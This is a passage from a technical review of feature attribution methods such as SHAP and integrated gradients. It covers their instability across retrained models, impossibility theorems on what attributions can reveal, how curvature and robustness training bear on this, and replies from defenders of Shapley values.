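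Caraker and colleagues also fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, five times and compared attention weights for neighbouring words. About 14.5% of the pairs were unstable, whether training took one pass through the data or three. Some of the datasets in the survey came from images, but they treated these as tables of features for decision trees and did not test saliency maps. Similar reversals seem likely within a saliency map because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, but this is an inference.

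A reversal can change the reason given to a person affected by a decision. Caraker and colleagues simulated loan applications in which salary, bonus and other kinds of income were correlated, and trained 25 models. For 43.2% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason for the rejection depended on which model was used.

### Averaging over models

The remedy Caraker and colleagues propose is to average the importance scores of $M$ separately trained models:

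$$\bar{\varphi}_j = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\varphi_j(f_i)$$

The variance of this average is the variance for one model divided by $M$. If two features are interchangeable, their averages approach the same value and the method reports a tie, so it loses completeness but gains stability.

Averages over a limited number of models are rarely exactly equal, so two features count as tied under a test if the average difference between them, divided by its standard error, is below 1.96. For 25 models with an average difference of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error is 0.1/√25 = 0.02, so the result is 1 and the features are tied.

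Averaging 25 models brought the reversal rate below 1% on artificial data. Perimeter and area in the breast cancer data were harder to separate. The rate was 45% for single models and 30% for averages of 25. It fell to zero for averages of 50, but Caraker and colleagues had only 50 models in total, so they could form only one such average and had no other to compare it with. By their formula, getting this pair in the wrong order no more than 5% of the time would take about 120 models.

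The average describes what models of this kind tend to use, which may not be what the one model a hospital or bank has installed uses. If half of the retrained meadow classifiers rely on the fence and half on the water trough, the averaged map marks both equally, although no single classifier uses both. Caraker and colleagues accept this limitation and suggest showing a single model's scores, with a warning, to someone who needs to find a fault in that model.

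### Steady under small changes, unsteady under retraining

Robustness training makes one network's attributions more stable between two nearly identical images. Caraker and colleagues hold the data fixed and change the model. Attributions can be perfectly stable when the image changes slightly but completely unstable when the model changes. Suppose two features are always equal in the training data. The linear models $f = x_1$ and $f' = x_2$ then make the same predictions on all of it. Each has zero curvature, so its gradient is the same for every input, but the gradient of $f$ is (1, 0) and that of $f'$ is (0, 1).

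Some forms of robustness training might still make maps more consistent across retrained models. In the linear example that Moayeri and colleagues used for shortcuts, splitting the weight equally between two matching features protects a model against $\ell_2$ attacks but not against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Adversarial training against $\ell_2$ attacks therefore favours $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ over either $f$ or $f'$, so retraining should produce similar maps each time. Training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks does not favour the equal split. Caraker and colleagues did not test robust models, so their experiments don't show whether the advantage of $\ell_2$ training carries over to deep networks.

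## Models that share attributions and behave differently

Retraining a model can reverse the attribution ranking of two features even when its predictions barely change. Conversely, two models can have the same attribution but react in opposite ways when the input changes.

The single-input models $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$ both output 0 at a baseline of 0 and 1 at an input of 1. Integrated gradients, which average the slope between baseline and input, give both models a score of 1. The slope of $f$ is 1 everywhere, while the slope of $g$ is $3 - 4x$, which falls from 3 at the baseline to −1 at the input and also averages 1. Raising the input from 1 to 1.1 therefore raises the output of $f$ to 1.1 but lowers the output of $g$ to 0.88.

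Suppose the output is a credit rating and the input is how much of their credit limit a person uses. Someone could read a score of 1 as advice to use more, which would raise their rating under $f$ but lower it under $g$. Checking that the scores add up to the change in the output would not reveal the problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that methods built to have this property pass the check trivially.

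*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; final version 2024) proves that this ambiguity affects a whole family of attribution methods.

### Completeness and linearity

The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. Completeness means, as before, that the scores $\Phi_j$ add up to the change in output, but the starting point can now be an average over many baselines:

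$$\sum_j \Phi_j(f, x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

Here $X$ is drawn from a baseline distribution, which is usually a single image for integrated gradients and a set of examples for SHAP.

Linearity concerns models that are sums of separate functions, one for each feature: $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$. In such a model, feature $j$ must get the score that $f_j$ would get on its own. Since completeness also applies to $f_j$ alone, the two properties together fix the score:

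$$\Phi_j(f, x) = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$$

Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The vanilla gradient, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation are not complete, so the theorem does not apply to them.

### What the user wants to know

People usually look at an attribution to predict what the model would do if something changed. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a test between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near the input. In recourse, where a person wants to change a decision, the hypotheses might be that a small increase in a feature raises the output ($H_0$) or lowers it ($H_1$). In a search for shortcuts, they might be that the output does not depend on the feature near this input, or that it does.

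The user sees the attribution and decides between the two. Let $h(\Phi)$ be the probability that the user chooses $H_1$ after seeing the scores $\Phi$. Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer for any model in $H_0$, and sensitivity is the lowest for any model in $H_1$:

$$\text{Spec} = \inf_{f \in H_0} \big(1 - h(\Phi(f,x))\big), \qquad \text{Sens} = \inf_{f \in H_1} h(\Phi(f,x))$$

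Someone who ignores the attribution and chooses $H_1$ 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 70%. The theorem states that no rule for reading the scores of a complete and linear method can guarantee more than such guessing:

$$\text{Sens} \le 1 - \text{Spec}$$

### Changing the model somewhere else

The proof needs two conditions. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any of the behaviours in question near the input with very different behaviour further away. The baseline must also lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood the question is about. Piecewise-linear functions meet the first condition, and ReLU networks can represent them.

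Suppose we want to know the effect of feature $j$ near $x_j = 1$, and $f_j(1) = 1$. The score is 1 minus the average of $f_j$ over the baseline distribution. Let half of that distribution lie near 1, where $f_j$ averages 1, and half lie far away. If $f_j$ averages −1 over the far half, its overall average is 0 and the score is 1. If it averages 11 over the far half, its overall average is 6 and the score is −5. Changing $f_j$ far from 1 can produce any other score in the same way, without affecting the slope near 1.

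For any such model in $H_0$, we can therefore construct a model in $H_1$ with the same attribution $a$. The user sees $a$ in both cases and chooses $H_1$ with the same probability $h(a)$. The sensitivity is at most $h(a)$ and the specificity at most $1 - h(a)$, so they add up to at most 1.

A score of zero is as ambiguous as a score of 1. Integrated gradients give 0 for $4x(1-x)$ because the function is 0 at both the baseline and the input, even though its slope at the input is −4. An engineer who took a score of zero to mean that a model ignores a hospital tag could be wrong for the same reason.

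The theorem concerns guarantees, so a user could still do well on most models they meet if those models rarely behave like the ones in the proof. But the opposite slopes can arise even in simple models. For $g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$, the score is positive for every input between 0 and 1, while the slope is negative above 0.75. If inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the score has the wrong sign for a quarter of them. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that for some simple polynomials the sign is wrong at least a quarter of the time.

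### Trained networks on eight datasets

Bilodeau and colleagues tested attribution methods on networks that nobody designed to be misleading. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then applied the methods to 20 test examples. The correct answers come from computing each network's output close to an example.

Users must choose how high a score has to be to count as evidence. Bilodeau and colleagues tried 40 thresholds and plotted sensitivity against one minus specificity, which gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Guessing falls on the diagonal, and a perfect test reaches the top left corner. The curves for SHAP and integrated gradients often stayed close to the diagonal, so the failure also occurs in models that were not constructed for the proof.

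These results are hard to summarise in a single number because the paper plots the curves but doesn't report the areas under them. The samples are also fairly small, since ten networks and 20 examples give only 200 combinations for each dataset. If 100 of them fall under each hypothesis, a point near the middle of the curve has a standard error of about five percentage points for any one feature, so small departures from the diagonal mean little.

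### How much curvature the sign can survive

Bilodeau and colleagues did not test robust models. Robustness training limits slopes and curvature. The calculation below, which is an illustration and not a published result, uses the one-input example to show how much this would help.

Suppose the output rises by 1 between the baseline at 0 and the input at 1, as it does for $f$ and $g$, and that the curvature is never more than $K$ in either direction. Going back from the input to a point $t$, the slope can then have been higher by at most $K(1-t)$:

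$$f'(t) \le f'(1) + K(1-t)$$

The total rise is the integral of the slope from 0 to 1, so

$$1 = \int_0^1 f'(t)\,dt \le f'(1) + \frac{K}{2}$$

and therefore

$$f'(1) \ge 1 - \frac{K}{2}$$

If $K$ is below 2, the slope at the input must be positive, so the score of 1 has the right sign. If $K$ is 2 or more, the slope need not be positive. For example, $2x - x^2$ has a curvature of size 2 and a slope of 0 at the input. The curvature of $g$ has size 4, which allows a slope as low as −1, and $g$ reaches that minimum at the input.

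Now let the baseline be at a distance $D$ and the total rise be $\Delta$. The same steps give a limit for the slope in the direction that leads from the baseline to the input:

$$\text{slope at the input} \ge \frac{\Delta}{D} - \frac{KD}{2}$$

This is certain to be positive only if $K < 2\Delta/D^2$. Doubling the distance to the baseline makes the condition four times as strict.

For photographs, that distance is large. If all 150,528 numbers in an image are 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, its distance from a black baseline is $0.5 \times \sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 194. If the logit rises by 10 between the baseline and the image, $K$ has to be below about 0.0005. The gradient can then change by no more than about 0.1 over the whole path, which is about twice the average slope.

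Even this would guarantee only the effect of brightening the whole image in proportion to its pixel values. For a single pixel, the average slope along the path and the slope at the image can differ by up to $KD/2$. If all pixels have equal scores, each has an average slope of about 0.00013, and $K$ must be below 0.0000014 to guarantee the sign of the slope at the image. That is 388 times stricter than the condition for the whole image. The condition would be looser for a map concentrated on a few pixels, because each of those pixels would have a steeper average slope.

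### Whether a robust network is simple enough

Bilodeau and colleagues note that their argument still works for piecewise-linear functions with limited slopes, so limiting slopes alone does not avoid the theorem. For example, a function can rise from 0 to 1.1 as the input goes from 0 to 0.9, and then fall with a slope of −1. Its steepest slope is only about 1.22. At an input of 1 its value is 1, so its integrated gradients score is 1, the same as for $f(x) = x$, even though the function is falling there. A model can therefore be insensitive to small changes and still have a score with the wrong sign for the effect of a small increase in the input.

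A strict enough limit on curvature would rule out this function, because its slope changes abruptly at 0.9. If every model in the class satisfied the condition derived above, the score would determine the sign, and the class would no longer be rich enough for the theorem to apply. But robustness training does not impose such a limit. It lowers the average loss or a penalty on training images, and a ReLU network still has corners, where curvature is, strictly speaking, infinite. A classifier that has to distinguish 1,000 kinds of object may also need more curvature than the condition allows.

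Robustness training also covers too little of the path for this purpose. An attack that changes every number in the photograph by 8 out of 255 levels moves it a distance of about 12, which is 6% of the distance to the black baseline. The training does little to constrain the network's behaviour on the remaining 94%, which consists of increasingly dark copies of the photograph.

The meadow example shows why the rest of the path matters. If the photograph is slightly above the brightness threshold, only the water trough affects the logit. But nearly all the points on the path from black lie below the threshold, where only the fence affects it, so integrated gradients would mark the fence.

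Judging from how they are trained, robust networks are probably still rich enough for the theorem to apply to integrated gradients with a distant baseline. A baseline closer to the image, such as a slightly blurred copy, would make the curvature condition much easier to meet, but the scores would explain only the difference between the photograph and its blurred copy.

### When a gradient narrows down the possibilities

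Low curvature helps the vanilla gradient more. If the slope at an input is 1 and the curvature is at most 4, the slope must stay positive within a distance of 1/4. If robustness training reduces the maximum curvature to 0.5, the slope stays positive within a distance of 2, so the same gradient is informative about a neighbourhood eight times as wide.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, turn this idea into a general definition. They start from a class of models $\mathcal{F}$ that a user considers possible. Let $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ contain the models that give the observed prediction for an input, and $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ those that also have the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if

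$$R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$$

where $R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the models in a class can fit random labels on $n$ points. An explanation that merely repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful, but it rules out no models and so is not informative.

| What the user knows about the model | Explanation | Informative? |
|---|---|---|
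| It is differentiable | Gradient | No |
| It stays within a small distance of a linear function | Gradient | No |
| Its slopes are limited | Gradient | No |
| Its slopes and its curvature are limited | Gradient | Yes |
| Its slopes are limited | Gradient, with a guarantee that it changes slowly nearby | Yes |
| It is a decision tree of any depth | SHAP | No |
| It is a decision tree of limited depth | SHAP | Yes, with enough points |

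*When an explanation narrows down the possible models, from Günther and colleagues.*

Even an almost linear model, as in the second row, can have a tiny, steep ripple like the one in Srinivas and Fleuret's example, and the gradient may then reflect only the ripple. The results for SHAP do not depend on such ripples, since SHAP averages over inputs far from the one it explains. A deep tree can have branches so narrow that they fit any set of points without affecting those averages.

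Günther and colleagues see a connection with the finding that robust models often have interpretable gradients. But their theorems are for tabular data, and they leave the consequences for images to future work. They also expect that integrated gradients might behave differently from the gradient. The definition of an informative explanation is generous, because even a tiny reduction in complexity is enough.

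The fifth row is the most useful for robustness training. It requires the developer to provide the gradient, a radius, and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within that radius. Robustness training could make a good guarantee of this kind possible, but an attack that fails to change the map does not prove one. For a ReLU network, the guarantee fails if the radius includes a point where the gradient jumps, so a smooth activation function would be a better starting point. Günther and colleagues doubt that current explanations without such additional information would be suitable under Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which they cite as an example of a legal right to an explanation.

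### Stability against advice

Even for a very smooth model, a stable attribution can fail to show people how to change a decision. Fokkema et al. (2023) prove that no attribution method can in general be both stable and sensitive to recourse.

A model with one input shows the conflict. Suppose the model outputs $x^2$ for input $x$, an output of at least 1 means approval, and a person can change their input by at most 1. Someone at 0.05 can reach 1 but not −1, so their attribution should be positive, indicating that they should increase the input. Someone at −0.05 can reach −1 but not 1, so their attribution should be negative. If the attribution changes continuously between these two inputs, it must be zero somewhere in between. Everyone in between can still get approval, but an attribution of zero doesn't indicate which way to change the input.

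The function $x^2$ has a curvature of 2 everywhere and gentle slopes in this range, so there is no obvious reason why robustness training would change it. Even if a penalty made the attribution steadier, people on the two sides would still need opposite advice. Fokkema et al. give counterexamples for SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, and suggest allowing several attributions for one input. A person at 0 could then receive both pieces of advice.

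### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues make two exceptions to their negative conclusions. The first is linear models, where a user can recover the slope by dividing a feature's score by its distance from the baseline. The second is questions about infinitesimal changes, because the gradient measures the effect of such changes by definition. Integrated gradients do not, as the two models with slopes of +1 and −1 show.

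For other questions, they recommend defining exactly what the user wants to know and then evaluating the model repeatedly. In the first example, evaluating each model at 0.9 and 1.1 is enough to see the difference. $f$ outputs 0.9 and 1.1, and $g$ outputs 1.08 and 0.88.

A feature that affects the model in only a small part of a neighbourhood takes more queries to detect. If the model responds to the feature in a fraction $p$ of the neighbourhood, the chance that $n$ random queries all miss that part is $(1-p)^n$. When $p$ is 1%, 230 queries have a 90% chance of finding it. When $p$ is 0.01%, the same chance takes about 23,000. Bilodeau and colleagues report a similar number in their worked example, roughly 20,000 queries for a sensitivity above 90%, although their formula gives about 22,000. Tens of thousands of queries is far more than the 20 to 300 steps of integrated gradients, but the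 user can say how likely the answer is to be right.

The method works only if the question is precise. "Does the hospital tag matter?" could be about darkening the tag slightly, moving it or removing it, and each requires different queries. Removing the tag also requires choosing what to replace it with, which is the same difficulty that deletion tests have.

Robustness training can reduce the number of queries needed to test a model directly. If a model's slope is never more than 2, its output within 0.05 of a query can differ from its output at the query by at most 0.1, so a search along one feature can use widely spaced queries. Varying all the pixels of a photograph still produces far too many combinations to cover this way. Formal verification is an alternative to sampling. *Don't Lie to Me* (Fel et al., 2023) uses it in an attribution method called EVA, which provides guarantees about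 an entire set of possible changes to the image.

### Replies from defenders

The theorem applies to the Shapley value because the axioms used to justify it include completeness and linearity. The usual argument for the Shapley value is that no other method satisfies all of these axioms. *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the theory, presents this uniqueness as a strong justification for the Shapley value's faithfulness.

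The uniqueness is less useful in practice than it sounds, because people apply the Shapley value in several ways. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that these versions can give very different results, and that some assign importance to features the model never uses. Suppose two features are always equal and average 0, and the model returns the first one. If a missing feature is estimated from the other, either feature alone determines the output, and at (1, 1) both get a score of 1/2. Sundararajan and Najmi propose Baseline Shapley, which replaces missing features with baseline values and has its own uniqueness proof. With a baseline of (0, 0), it correctly gives scores of 1 and 0. Baseline Shapley still gives $f$ and $g$ the same score of 1, so the later theorem applies to it too.

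*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) also keeps Shapley values and proposes a new definition of SHAP scores. It responds to other examples of misleading scores, not to the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues.

A stronger defence of integrated gradients is that they are meant to divide the change in output from baseline to input among the features, and they do. By that standard, scores of 1 for both $f$ and $g$ are correct. If an engineer uses an X-ray without the tag as the baseline for the same X-ray with it, the scores add up to the exact effect of the tag. The engineer could get the same total by running the model on both images and subtracting the outputs, so the attribution is useful here only if the engineer also wants to know how that effect divides among the pixels.

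*Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, an essay by someone who wrote a book on SHAP, defends the methods on practical grounds, arguing that they are worth using as long as they do more good than harm. Its main example is a plot of SHAP scores for many inputs against a feature's value, which reproduces the slope of a linear model and the curves of an additive one. The same plot would distinguish $f$ from $g$, since the scores for $g$ fall from 1.08 at 0.9 to 0.88 at 1.1 with a baseline of 0. With a single feature, though, the plot is just a graph of the model's output, so distinguishing the two models this way amounts to evaluating them at many inputs, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

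Even for linear models, a correct score is easy to misread. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews proofs that Shapley values, integrated gradients and several other methods give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target. Suppose one measurement is the signal plus noise and a second is the same noise alone. A model can recover the signal perfectly by subtracting the second from the first. The second measurement gets a nonzero score because the model uses it, but if the signal indicated a disease, a doctor could wrongly conclude from the score that the second measurement was related to the disease.

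*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found that attribution scores for a language model's features correlated better with the size of each feature's effect than with its direction. The researchers directly changed 116 features identified by a sparse autoencoder, a tool for breaking down a network's internal activity, and compared the effects with the attributions. With a linear classifier, scores from SHAP and integrated gradients had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effect and −0.05 with its direction. The classifier's own weights had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction. One possible reason is that a SHAP score in a linear model multiplies the weight by the feature's distance from its average, so a feature with a positive weight gets a negative score whenever its value is below average. With a small neural network as the classifier,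 both methods had a correlation of 0.28 with size, and no method significantly predicted direction.
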